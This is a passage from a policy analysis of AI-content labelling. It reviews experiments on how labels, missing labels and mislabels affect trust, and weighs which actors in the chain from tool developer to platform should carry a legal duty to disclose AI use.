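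The calculation assumes that the side effect is the same for fakes as for genuine pictures. With the lower figure of 0.011, a third of the labels would give about a quarter of the benefit. The calculation also assumes that the effect stays constant as coverage changes, but people might rely more on missing labels if they expected nearly complete coverage.

So losing a mark along the chain does more harm than leaving one reader uninformed. When the charity's designer exports the town hall picture without its metadata, or D's picture desk crops out a label, the labels on other pictures make this one slightly more believable. People who intend to deceive are the most likely to strip marks or use tools that add none, so the worst fakes may benefit most from honest people's labels.

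One possible remedy is to label genuine content too. Pennycook and colleagues found that adding "Verified" labels to some headlines removed the side effect, presumably because readers no longer took a missing warning as approval. Pawelczyk and colleagues propose testing a similar label, such as "Human-made", for pictures. From 2027, California will require platforms to show camera records, which might work in the same way, but only if enough photographs have them.

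### Labels on the wrong content

A label can also end up on a genuine photograph. In the third group of the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, a third of the pictures were mislabeled, so some AI images had no label and some human-made ones did. People still followed the labels. They believed both false and true claims with AI pictures more often than the group that saw only correct labels. For human-made pictures, the differences were too small to rule out chance. Altay and Gilardi found that the label lowered ratings of human-written headlines as well.

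People followed the labels without fully trusting them. Even in the group with only correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed AI images without a label, although there were none. The question may have suggested this to them. Still, 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues also held focus groups with 18 people, many of whom said that mistakes would make them lose confidence in the labels. Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info" after users complained that it had wrongly flagged their pictures. The new wording is harder to call false, but it tells people less.

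### How far the experiments reach

The samples leave out many of the people labels should protect. In the German experiment, the average age was 31 and only 0.5% of participants were 65 or older. Older participants found the AI images somewhat more authentic, so a more typical sample might have believed the images more to begin with. The British sample avoids most of this problem, but that study covered only one policy.

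Nearly all the measurements come from a single sitting per person. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person one post, and Wang and colleagues one article. People who see dozens of labels a day may stop noticing them, or may learn what they mean and stop treating them as a judgment of whether the content is true. Wittenberg and colleagues report that earlier research on warning labels suggests repeated exposure weakens their effect.

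The feeds were also artificial. Half the pictures in the German experiment involved AI, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues told people that their task was to identify false claims. People scrolling through a real feed get no such instruction. Even in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, where people saw only one post, some said they had missed the label at first. The direct effects on real platforms are therefore probably smaller. These experiments also measured only whether people said they would share a post.

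The experiments with known dates all took place between August 2023 and April 2025, before China's or the EU's labelling rules took effect. Readers have had much more contact with AI since then and may now have firmer views about what a label means, or what a missing label means on a platform that has to add them.

Most of the experiments also removed clues about the content's source. Pawelczyk et al. and Höltervennhoff et al. blurred account names, and Gallegos et al. gave their messages no named author or institution. A reader who saw the town hall picture on platform E would see newspaper D's name beside it, and might trust the picture for that reason, regardless of the label.

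## Whether it matters who places the label

Suppose platform E's software finds company B's watermark in newspaper D's post and adds "AI-generated" under the town hall picture. Readers will trust the picture less, as they should, but some will also trust D less, although D didn't know that AI was involved. They might have trusted D more if D had put the same words in its own caption. This matters for any duty to disclose, because people who expect a label to make readers trust them less have a reason to avoid being labelled.

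A label can reach the reader in three ways:

| Situation | Example | What readers might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The author discloses | Charity C writes "AI-generated image" under the picture in its appeal | C is open about using AI |
| An intermediary adds a label with the author's knowledge | C ticks the AI box when it posts the picture on E, and E displays a notice | C was open, if the notice shows who declared the AI |
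| An intermediary reveals AI use that the author or publisher did not mention | E finds the watermark in D's post | D hid the AI or failed to check |

Most of the research concerns people and organisations that disclose their own AI use. A few experiments test what happens when someone else exposes it, and the least evidence is on labels that an intermediary adds with the author's knowledge.

### People who admit using AI

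In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann summarise their 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. People consistently had less trust in somebody who disclosed AI use than in somebody who didn't. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students had 16% less trust in a professor who used AI for grading, investors had 18% less in firms whose advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients had 20% less in graphic designers who disclosed it.

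The trust penalty remained even when the discloser said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had checked the result. Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found that a mild definition of "AI-generated" removed the penalty for headlines. The results may differ because readers want a headline to be accurate, whoever wrote it, while students expect a professor to grade their work personally. Schilke and Reimann argue that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so AI use makes the work seem less legitimate. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026) likewise attributes the loss of trust to a departure from norms that people take for granted.

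In the experiments published in OBHDP (2025), the penalty applied whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so a charity is unlikely to gain much sympathy by explaining that the law requires its label. But the experiments compared people who disclosed AI use with people who disclosed nothing. If everyone obeyed a disclosure rule, only people who hadn't used AI would disclose nothing, and readers might get used to seeing labels on everything else.

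An AI label can reduce a message's credibility even if it doesn't reduce the author's. For *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four health messages in December 2024. The messages were real posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, on subjects such as hearing loss. As far as the team knew, people had made them. Some participants saw a badge and caption stating that AI had generated or edited the message, while others saw a denial that AI was used or no statement about AI.

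The AI notice lowered the credibility of the messages by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale, and a notice that said "edited" did no better than one that said "generated". The results section also reports a small drop, 0.18 points, in how trustworthy people found the CDC, but according to the discussion, early disclosure didn't affect the agency's credibility.

People who saw the notice also answered fewer questions about the messages correctly. In a logistic regression, their odds of a correct answer were 17% lower. The paper describes this as learning 17% less, which seems to be a misreading of the result. Participants got about 6.3 of the eight questions right on average, so the loss is only about a quarter of a question.

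### News outlets that disclose

A newspaper that labels its own AI use can lose trust even if readers don't think less of the article. In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans read one of three AI-written articles from an invented outlet. Some articles carried a notice that AI had generated them. The notice lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, but people rated the article about equally accurate and fair with or without it.

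The loss of trust was greatest among people who already trusted news most and knew most about how journalists work. It mostly disappeared when the article listed the sources the AI had used. More than 80% of participants still wanted news organisations to tell them about AI use.

An invented outlet has no reputation to protect it, but *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) used a real article from The Conversation, which publishes journalism by academics. The researchers showed 2,870 people in Britain the article with either a press agency's photograph or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a credit line naming the image's source. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group then chose to sign up for the outlet's newsletter, and the differences between groups could be due to chance.

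Many participants could not tell which image they had seen. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2% said it was AI-generated, and naming the agency reduced this only to 42.9%. People who thought the image was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph.

Adena and colleagues also report that AI images raised demand by about 10 points among people who misidentified the image. The increase follows from how they divided the participants, so it isn't evidence that concealing AI use raises demand. In this group, people shown the AI image thought it was real and people shown the real photograph thought it was AI, so the comparison shows again that people who suspect AI sign up less. It doesn't prove that suspicion caused them to stay away, since people who already disliked the outlet may have been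 more likely to suspect it of using AI.

The evidence on whether more detailed notices reassure readers is mixed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested a one-line notice and a longer one that described AI's tasks, mentioned human review and gave an address for reporting errors. Half of the participants were willing to subscribe to an outlet without notices, compared with 44% after one-line notices and 28% after detailed ones. Detailed notices also lowered trust in lifestyle articles, though not in political ones. People who saw any notice checked the article's sources more often, which seems good, and about two-thirds said they preferred the detailed version. However, the team recruited only 40 people, all from around one research institute, and excluded six who had missed at least one notice. The overall drop in willingness to subscribe could be due to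 chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the drop on articles that AI had mostly written.

Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports the opposite effect of detail. In one of its two experiments, confidence in the news organisation rose as the notice explained more about how and why journalists had used AI, but never above the level without a notice. Trusting News, which helps newsrooms earn trust, also worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that put notices on real stories. Of the readers who answered a survey, 42% said the notice made them less likely to trust the story and 30% said more likely. These readers chose to respond, and many probably had strong views about AI.

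Its randomised experiments found smaller effects. In one, notices about transcribing interviews or analysing documents slightly reduced trust in an invented outlet. In the other, notices about translation made almost no difference to trust in USA Today and Swissinfo. A known outlet may lose less trust, but the AI tasks also differed between the experiments, so they can't show whether it does.

Small losses are consistent with the wider literature. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"* found only ten studies of disclosure notices in news. Most showed either no effect or an effect that depended on circumstances. Readers were more sceptical when a notice suggested full automation without mentioning human oversight. Newspaper D could probably label an AI illustration without losing many readers, particularly if it explained who had checked the article.

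### Exposure by somebody else

People seem to lose more trust when someone else exposes their AI use than when they admit it. In experiments by Schilke and Reimann, trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use, for example after running a detector. Schilke told Ober that being exposed was "the worst possible outcome" for trust.

Long and colleagues measured the difference. One group read all four health messages without a notice and was then told that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had used generative AI for posts like these and had decided not to disclose it. This group rated the agency's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower (about a third of a standard deviation) than people who had seen a notice from the start, and also found the agency less transparent. However, disclosing early did not clearly make the agency seem more transparent than saying nothing.

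The news story accused the agency of deliberately hiding its AI use, whereas a platform's "AI-generated" label under D's post doesn't imply that D hid anything. Some readers may still suspect concealment, but the penalty is probably smaller. D hid nothing, but the experiment can't separate the harm of being caught from the harm of having hidden something.

Platform E could protect honest publishers by contacting them before it labels their posts, as long as it does so quickly. D could then add its own notice and explain where the picture came from. E could also use wording that doesn't imply dishonesty, such as "Our software found an AI watermark in this image". Readers might then take their questions to the charity and the freelancer, who knew more than D.

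### Who issues the warning

If readers trust some labellers more than others, the same label could have different effects depending on who places it. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, tested this for warnings about false claims. In May 2023, 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter each saw eight posts, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. For the other groups, the false posts carried a warning from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool.

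All four kinds of warning lowered trust in the false posts. The AI tool's warning had the largest effect, by a modest margin, followed by those from fact-checkers, other users and the platform. All the warnings except those from other users also significantly reduced people's willingness to share the posts. The AI tool's warning worked better than every other source's among people who distrusted news organisations, but no better among people who trusted them.

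These warnings were about falsehood, not AI origin, so the results only partly apply to AI labels. A reader who suspects fact-checkers of political bias may prefer a machine's verdict on whether a claim is true. Whether AI made a picture is usually less political, so the source of the label may matter less. Horne's warnings also never appeared on a true post, so the experiment can't show how readers react to a labeller that makes mistakes. Earlier studies that Horne cites differ on which sources work best. One found that warnings from fact-checkers deterred sharing better than those from news media, the public or AI, while another found little difference among liberals between warnings from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms.

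A direct test would show people the same AI-made picture with the same notice, and vary only whether the creator, the newspaper or the platform had placed it. Horne, and Long and colleagues, each varied part of this. *Unspectacular Feed* came closer by mixing posts whose creators had declared AI use with posts that a detector had flagged, all about a conflict between the United States and Iran. Fifteen viewers rated their comfort with each disclosure on a five-point scale. Three of the declared posts averaged between 3.40 and 3.87, while the two flagged posts averaged 3.13 and 3.27. This small advantage for creator declarations could easily come from the pictures, which were all different.

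The viewers could also accept a disclosure without believing the picture. One image of a world leader that carried an AI disclosure scored 3.53 for the disclosure but 1.73 for authenticity. Disclosing AI use may help a creator's reputation even though it rightly lowers belief in the image. Eleven of the 15 viewers said a profile showing how often a creator had disclosed AI helped them judge that creator.

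On real platforms, readers often can't see who placed a label. Meta's notice states whether the label came from technical signals or from the uploader, while TikTok's only identifies the content as AI-generated. Without that information, readers can't tell an uploader who disclosed AI use from one whose content the platform detected.

### "Made with AI"

Intermediaries can also label content that should not be labeled. In spring 2024, Meta began labeling pictures "Made with AI" when their metadata indicated AI use, and photographers soon found the label on their own photographs. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, saw it on his photograph of a basketball game. He said Instagram had kept the label even though he had unticked it.

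The metadata in such cases was often accurate. Editing programs such as Photoshop wrote an AI code into the file when somebody used a generative tool, even to remove a small blemish. Meta then turned that code into a misleading label, which suggested that AI had made the whole picture.

In July 2024, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which people could tap for an explanation. In September it moved the notice into the post's menu for pictures that AI had only edited, but kept it visible on wholly generated ones. The change spared photographers a false accusation, but it would also hide the notice on a real photograph of the town hall with floodwater added. People often miss hidden notices. In the experiment by Trusting News, more than 80% noticed a disclosure at the bottom or side of an article, but only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over it.

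Asking creators to disclose AI use doesn't guarantee correct labels either, even if they mean well. In *Unspectacular Feed*, 15 creators each filled in disclosure forms for three still images. One chose "audio cleanup" for all three. Only six marked nearly the whole area of an image that AI had generated in full. But a creator's error affects their own post, whereas a platform can repeat the same error on millions of posts by people who never agreed to the label.

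### Why a wrong label needs an appeal

A wrong AI label can reduce a photographer's credibility and audience. In the experiments by Altay and Gilardi, readers also gave lower ratings to headlines that wrongly carried an AI label. In December 2026, Meta began to limit the reach of unlabeled realistic AI content, so a detector that mistakes a genuine photograph for an undisclosed AI image can now keep the photograph out of people's recommendations.

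False labels also help people who want to deny real events. A politician filmed taking a bribe can claim that the video is AI-generated, and a platform's mistaken label would support that claim. The person who filmed it needs a way to correct the label while people are still watching.

Sekwenz argues that users must be able to learn why a platform labelled their content, which parts it thinks AI made and what the consequences are. They should also be able to supply evidence and appeal. Research on Twitter's warning labels found inconsistencies between languages and formats, so errors may affect some users more than others. Photographers who work in a language that the platform's software handles badly could need appeals more often.

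An explanation must be specific enough for the author to answer it. "Our system detected AI" gives a photographer nothing to dispute. If the notice cites a metadata code from an editing program, the photographer can explain that the program only removed dust. If it cites a detector's score, the photographer can send the original camera file, the frames taken before and after, or a signed record from the camera. Someone with an old phone and one compressed copy has less to send, so a fair procedure can't treat missing evidence as proof of AI.

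Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain free of charge when a platform restricts the visibility of their posts, and software alone may not decide the complaint. This would cover a photograph that Meta stops recommending. A label by itself may not count as a restriction, although some platforms report labels to the EU's database of restrictions. Someone whose photograph is falsely labelled "AI-generated" but keeps its reach might therefore have no right to complain under the Act.

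Appeals also have limits. They correct only errors that somebody notices and has time to dispute. If newspaper D posts a photographer's picture and E mislabels it, D has to make the complaint and may not care enough to do so. A correction three days later won't reach most people who saw a breaking news photograph on the first day.

### The reward for silence

Authors usually know best whether they used AI, so a law could require them to disclose it. But the evidence on trust suggests that authors who complied would lose readers' trust, while those who stayed silent would lose it only if somebody found out. Toff and Simon conclude that news organisations may have less incentive to be open. Newspapers seem to behave this way, since very few of the flagged articles that Russell and colleagues read by hand disclosed AI use, though some of those newspapers may never have considered the question.

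The figures from Long and colleagues suggest, roughly, that if disclosure lowers trust in an organisation by 0.18 points and exposure lowers it by a further 0.50, disclosure is the better choice when the chance of exposure is above 0.18 ÷ 0.68, or about 26%. If their discussion section is right that early disclosure doesn't harm the source at all, disclosure is the better choice at any risk of exposure. But these estimates count only the organisation's reputation. Disclosure also makes the message less credible, so an advertiser who cares mainly about immediate sales would have reason to disclose only at a much higher risk of exposure.

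Publishers who don't disclose AI use can face suspicion even when nobody exposes them. Nearly half of the people who saw a real photograph in the experiment by Adena and colleagues already thought it was AI-generated. But this suspicion falls on honest and dishonest publishers alike, so it doesn't reward disclosure. Denying AI use doesn't seem to help honest publishers much either. In the health experiment, messages that denied AI use were not clearly more credible than messages that didn't mention AI.

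Schilke and Reimann suggest that the threat of exposure can make people comply with a mandatory disclosure rule if it is strictly enforced with tools such as AI detectors. Stricter detection would also put more false labels on genuine work, so enforcement would need a good appeals process. The alternative is to reduce the penalty for admitting AI use. Schilke and Reimann recommend workplaces that treat AI use as normal, and the penalty may shrink as more people use AI themselves. In a Trusting News survey, more than 40% of people who used AI at least weekly said that a disclosure made them *more* likely to trust a story. In *Unspectacular Feed*, 11 of the 15 creators thought that the effort of detailed disclosure added credibility, but eight said it could discourage them from using AI.

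For the town hall picture, the freelancer first has to decide whether to tell charity C about the AI. If C's staff resemble the clients in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, their trust in a designer who admits using AI would be about 20% lower, and they might hire somebody else next time. A freelancer who says nothing will probably keep C's trust unless a detector or a journalist reveals the AI use. Charity C, newspaper D and platform E then have to work out from the file whether AI was used, which the freelancer could simply have told them.

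## Arguments for placing the duty at each point

No authority can make every freelancer admit to using AI, so most of the dispute about disclosure is over which other actors the law should bind. The four main options are the companies that make AI models and tools, those who use AI or publish its output, platforms, or all of them, with each required to pass the information on to the next.

### Developers and providers

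Some of the best arguments for acting at the source come from a proposal about a different harm. Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), in *Deepfake Liability*, want American courts to hold AI companies liable for sexual deepfakes, as they hold manufacturers liable for defective products. They reason roughly as follows:

1. The people who make deepfakes are too numerous to police and hard to identify, and most of them couldn't pay damages anyway.
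2. American platforms are immune, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields them from liability for what users post.
3. The problem would be much smaller without the AI companies' tools.
4. Those companies take the profits and ignore the cost to others.
5. They are in the best position to change the tools.

This argument's claims about AI companies also apply to disclosure, but its claims about everyone else apply less well. Charity C and newspaper D have names, addresses and some money, and several countries already place labelling duties on platforms.

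A bigger difference is that when a tool refuses to make a sexual deepfake, it prevents that deepfake, whatever anyone does next. But when company B's tool marks the town hall picture, the reader learns nothing until somebody reads the mark and displays a notice. The argument therefore supports a duty to mark much better than it supports holding B responsible for a misled reader.

Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) extend the case for acting at the source to detection. In *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem*, they propose that a company should have to demonstrate a reliable detector for its system's output before the public may use the system. Only the company can build some kinds of detector, such as one that checks content against a private log of everything the system has generated. B might recognise the town hall picture from its log even after the charity's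 designer had removed the metadata. But B would have to keep a copy of everything its customers made, and the log wouldn't include output from models that people run on their own computers.

Enforcement is easiest against the company that supplies the AI tool, because an authority can type a prompt into the tool and check the result. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Schäfer and Schönenberger, 1998), a survey of the economics of accident law, explains that if only some injurers have to pay, those who do must pay proportionally more, or the incentive to take care weakens. An authority that caught nine in ten unmarked tools would need fines of about 1.1 times the harm. If it caught one in a hundred unlabelled charity appeals, it would need fines of a hundred times the harm, which few courts would impose on a small charity.

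### Deployers and publishers

The argument for placing the duty on deployers, the people or organisations that use AI to make content, is that a picture needs a label only if it could mislead somebody. That depends on the caption, the setting and the audience, which developers can't see. The deployer knows all three, chose to publish, expects to gain from it, and can write the notice in a few words. The EU places its labelling duty for deep fakes on deployers, which fits this reasoning.

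Knott and colleagues extend the duty to outlets that receive content from others. They presume that most established outlets publish AI content only by accident and depend on their readers' trust. Because such outlets also reach many people, the team thinks they have a moral duty to run reliable detectors on everything they publish and to flag any AI content they find. The team recommends that lawmakers consider making this compulsory. The researchers would also keep some duty to flag AI text that an editor has reviewed, which the EU exempts. They argue that "human review" is too vague to show how closely anyone read the text, that people who check large amounts of machine output tend to defer to it, and that readers are entitled to know how much AI an outlet uses.

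The weak point in this argument is the word "reliable", because the public detectors available in August 2026 covered fewer than half of the large AI companies that one survey examined. Under a duty to run them on every picture, many AI images would have gone undetected, and less careful detectors would have put false labels on real photographs. D could also ask its supplier, without using a detector.

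Asking takes time, so the duty to ask needs a limit. Schäfer and Schönenberger describe a test from the American judge Learned Hand, under which people are careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost them less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a call to the charity costs D €15 of an editor's time, that 2% of dramatic pictures from outside are undisclosed AI, and that each of these does €1,000 of harm. The expected harm is €20, so D should make the call. For a portrait of the charity's director, with a probability of 0.2%, the expected harm is €2 and D can skip the call.

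The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which Knott and colleagues cite, goes further and recommends that outlets avoid AI content that mimics real photographs and recordings. D would then have to leave out the town hall picture, so it would not need a label. But D would still need to find out that the picture was AI-made.

Those who use AI also have the strongest reason not to disclose it, because people who do tend to lose some trust. An authority enforcing the duty has to watch a vast number of charities, agencies and small businesses, and often prove what somebody knew.

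### Platforms

Platforms are few and large, and a change to one platform's software can affect the posts that millions of people see. Knott and colleagues also argue that a newspaper that wants to keep its readers has some reason to check its pictures, while a social network has less to gain from appearing trustworthy. They conclude that the law should require social media companies to run reliable detectors on every post and flag what they find.

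Their proposals also go beyond labeling. A platform could reduce the reach of accounts that post masses of AI content for advertising revenue, let users opt out of AI content entirely, or cap the total volume of AI content it spreads, as governments cap pollution from heavy industry.

Platforms' poor record on labeling AI content supports a legal duty only if they could do better. *Human or AI?* (Lockhart and Tessono, 2025) concluded that the platforms' approach to labels wasn't working and called for more effective methods. A duty to read and display marks would address the cases in which a platform ignored a mark in the file, but a duty to identify unmarked content would require something that nobody does reliably yet.

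For the report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of signed provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. High confidence requires either a valid signed record that matches the file or a watermark that leads to a stored record. Microsoft recommends that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker signals to forensic specialists. A platform that followed this advice could not use China's "suspected" label. It would also show nothing under the town hall picture if the record was lost, however sure its detector was.

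A law could at least replace the platforms' own rules with a single definition. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found 18 platforms with rules on disclosing or labelling AI content. OnlyFans and Pixabay require disclosure of all AI content, while Behance and Flickr only encourage it. Most of the others exempt unrealistic content and minor edits, but each sets its own threshold for how much AI use counts. But a duty on platforms would not inform people who see the picture in D's printed edition or on a leaflet from C.

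### A shared duty with a required handover

Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights group WITNESS, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AI rules need a "pipeline of responsibility" across models, developers and deployers. He argued in that testimony, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Gregory, 2023), that it is unreasonable to expect ordinary people to spot realistic fakes and that no single technical fix will be enough. If nobody in the chain has all the knowledge and control needed, each actor has to contribute what it can.

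WITNESS's *Building human rights oriented guidelines for synthetic media* (2023) gives an example of how responsibility for provenance could be shared. Model developers would track the sources of their training data, and toolmakers would build in the means to record provenance. Creators would not maliciously tamper with the record, and distributors would let viewers explore it.

The EU already divides the work of disclosure by role, as DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means* (2026) explains. A required handover would go further by making what deployers can now only ask for by contract a legal duty for everyone from the freelancer to platform E.

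A strict version of the duty would require everybody to preserve signed records, and many small organisations would need new software to do so. A lighter version would forbid people to knowingly remove a mark or label and require them to pass on in words what they know. C could comply by adding one line to a web page, and could write "AI-generated" without naming the freelancer, which would reduce the privacy risk.

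The table applies the five tests to the four positions.

| Test | Developers and providers | Deployers and publishers | Platforms | Shared, with handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Know that AI made it, but not how people will use it | Deployers know both; a publisher that reprints may know neither | Know only what marks, uploaders and detectors reveal | Each learns what the one before knew |
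| Control | Can add a mark but can't protect it later | Write the caption and can keep or remove a label | Control the display and can keep or remove marks | Each controls one step |
| Contact with the audience | Usually none | Direct, for their own audience | Direct, for their own users | Through the last actor in the chain |
| Cost | Low per picture, but heavy for a small firm | Low for a caption, higher for checks | High to set up, low per post | Low per step if words are enough |
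| Ease of enforcement | Good for public tools, poor for downloaded models | Poor, because there are so many | Good for reading marks, poor for detection | Poor unless each step leaves a trace |

### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that when more than one person could have prevented an accident, the law should hold liable the one who could have done so at the lowest cost, known as the cheapest cost avoider. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that if bargaining were free, people would agree among themselves that this person should take care. Since they usually can't bargain with everyone they might one day harm, a court should choose the person they would have chosen.

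The freelancer and D's readers will never negotiate, so this part of the argument applies. If, to use invented figures, writing "AI-generated" cost the freelancer 10 cents' worth of time, asking the freelancer cost C €2, and ringing the charity cost D €15, the duty would fall on the freelancer, whose cost is lowest.

But Calabresi's rule is meant for cases in which one person's care is enough. Schäfer and Schönenberger distinguish these from accidents that both sides must take care to prevent. The town hall picture is mostly of the second kind, because the freelancer's note costs only 10 cents but achieves nothing if C's designer leaves it off the website. The rule can therefore identify a cheap first step but not a complete solution.

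Placing the duty on the freelancer is cheap only if we ignore the cost of enforcement. Calabresi wanted the law to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the costs of precautions and of running the system. If an authority has to spend €500 to find each freelancer who fails to disclose, B's mark may be the cheaper choice even though it conveys less information.

The cheapest avoider also varies from picture to picture. It is D if D's own desk generated the flood picture, and perhaps E if a stranger reposted the picture with a false caption. A court can choose between them after the event, when it knows the facts, but a disclosure law has to name a type of actor in advance and will name the wrong one for some pictures.

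### Shared responsibility in teams

Sharing the duty may encourage free riding. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that people who share the result of joint work have a reason to rely on each other's efforts. Suppose two parties, D and E, must split a €100 fine equally whenever an AI picture reaches readers without a label, and D could prevent this with checks that cost €60. The checks would save the two parties €100 in total, so D ought to make them, but D doesn't because its own share of the saving is only €50.

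Holmstrom's remedy is to have an outsider run an incentive scheme in which the penalties don't have to add up to the harm. A regulator could fine D and E €100 each for a €100 harm. D would then gain €40 by checking, unless it expected E to check. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that the remedy doesn't generally work when people are averse to risk. A small charity that could face a full fine for D's mistake might stop using freelancers' pictures, including genuine photographs.

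The problem is smaller for disclosure than the theory suggests, because the individual steps often leave evidence that authorities can check. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* sets out the standard team model, in which only the team's total output is observable, so pay can depend only on that total. A missing label is like that total, but an authority can also test B's tool, compare the picture on C's website with D's copy, and upload a marked file to E. It can then penalise the actor that failed and spare the others.

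This suggests separate duties with a clear standard for each step. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain why that works in accident law. If each side can escape liability by taking proper care, each has a reason to do so, because otherwise it could be the one that pays. This depends on courts setting the right standard and on someone being able to check whether people met it. Free riding inside one organisation may need a simpler solution. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, consider when declaring one person responsible solves a free-rider problem, and D could apply this by making one picture editor answerable for labels.

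The theory also fits badly because team members have at least agreed to work together, whereas the freelancer has never heard of E and might prefer that nobody mentioned the AI. Even a well-designed penalty has no effect on someone who doesn't know the duty exists.

### Duties in series and in parallel

Two duties can depend on each other or back each other up, and it matters a great deal which. The percentages below are invented.

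Suppose that AI tools mark 60% of the pictures they produce, that 80% of the marks survive until the platform receives the file, and that the platform displays a label on 70% of the pictures that still have a mark. Each duty relies on the one before, so if the rates are independent, readers see a label on 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 34%, of the pictures, which is lower than any of the three rates.

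Improving the weakest step raises the total most. Ten more percentage points of marking would bring it to 39%, compared with 38% for ten more points of survival or display. Even if platforms displayed every mark they received, the total would be only 48%, because the other 52% of the pictures would reach them without a mark.

Suppose the publisher labels 30% of AI pictures and the platform independently labels 40%. A picture goes unlabelled only if both fail to label it, which happens in 42% of cases (0.7 × 0.6). The other 58% have at least one label.

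Having both the publisher and the platform label pictures helps less if they look for the same mark, because both will miss pictures that lack it. Suppose 60% of pictures are marked and 80% of those marks survive, so 48% of pictures still have a mark, and neither actor labels a picture without one. To label 30% of all pictures, the publisher must label 62.5% of those with a mark, and the platform must label about 83% of them to reach 40%. If their misses are otherwise independent, both miss about 6% of marked pictures (0.375 × 0.167), so 45% of all pictures get a label (0.48 × 0.94). The publisher then adds only 5 points to the platform's 40%, instead of the 18 it would add if the two did not depend on the same mark.

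If two actors label shares *a* and *b* of all pictures, and both rely on a mark present in a share *m*, together they label a share *a* + *b* − *ab*/*m*. A smaller *m* means more overlap. The overlap would be even greater if the publisher and the platform had trouble identifying the same pictures.

It would therefore help more for the publisher to ask its supplier than to read the mark a second time. If asking produced a label for 30% of the pictures, independently of the 34% labelled through the mark, the total labelled would be 1 − 0.66 × 0.7, or about 54%. In practice the two routes would not be fully independent, because a careless charity probably loses both the metadata and the freelancer's email.

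### A model of platform detection and creator disclosure

These calculations treat people's behaviour as fixed, but creators may change what they make once they have to disclose it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, a paper of January 2026 by Juan Wu, Zhe Zhang and Amit Mehra, models this for one platform. The platform can leave creators alone and label whatever its detector flags. Or it can require creators to disclose AI use, and penalise those whom the detector catches. The model makes these assumptions:

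- A post made without AI has quality 1 and costs *c* to make. An AI post has quality *v*, which can be higher or lower than 1, and costs only a fraction *δ* of *c*.
- Revenue rises with quality. The platform keeps a share *r* and the creator gets the rest.
- When viewers know that AI made a post, they value it at a fraction *f* of its quality. This fraction is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it is low in fields where people care about authenticity.
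- The detector is right with probability *β*, whether or not AI made the post. Creators can correct false alarms at no cost.
- A creator caught hiding AI use pays a penalty *p* and loses further trust, so that viewers value the post at *fkv*, with *k* below 1.

A creator who uses AI and discloses it earns (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*. A creator who uses AI and hides it earns (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc*, because the detector misses the post with probability 1 − *β* and viewers then value it at the full *v*. Each creator compares these two payoffs with the 1 − *r* − *c* they would earn from a post made without AI.

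The paper's figures use a detector that is right 60% of the time, *k* = 0.8, a 30% commission and *c* = 0.5. If AI also cuts costs by 40% and AI posts are equal in quality to human ones, then under the formulas, without a disclosure rule, 48% of creators use AI and 19% of all posts are unlabelled AI content. With a disclosure rule, a small penalty is enough to make everyone honest, and the share of creators using AI falls to 29%. The platform's revenue rises by about 3%, because the AI posts that disappear are those whose viewers minded most. Creators' total profit falls by about 8%.

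At these values, compulsory disclosure raises the platform's profit only if AI quality is between about 0.71 and 1.29 times human quality. Below that range nobody uses AI, so there is nothing to disclose. Above it, AI posts are so good that labelling them loses the platform more engagement than it protects. If AI saves only 10% of the cost, the range narrows to between 0.93 and 1.07. The paper concludes that compulsory disclosure raises the platform's profit only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both moderate. When AI is very good, the platform's best penalty falls to zero, even if it has a disclosure rule.

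The model's main weakness for policy is that it maximises the platform's profit and leaves out the harm of being deceived. Someone who believes in the fake flood at the town hall counts as an engaged viewer. In the model, compulsory disclosure always makes AI use more visible, even when the platform loses money by it. The result can therefore support a legal duty, since a platform left to itself would drop its disclosure rule just when AI content became most convincing.

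Several other assumptions are doubtful:

- Real detectors make different numbers of mistakes on AI and human work, and appeals cost time and may come too late.
- The model has no marks. With them, a platform could catch the output of some tools easily and that of others hardly ever, so creators who wanted to hide AI use would switch tools.
- Viewers in the model take every unlabelled post at face value, while real viewers are often suspicious.
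- Everyone in the model knows whether their own post is AI-made. Newspaper D, which reprinted the picture in good faith, has no place in it.

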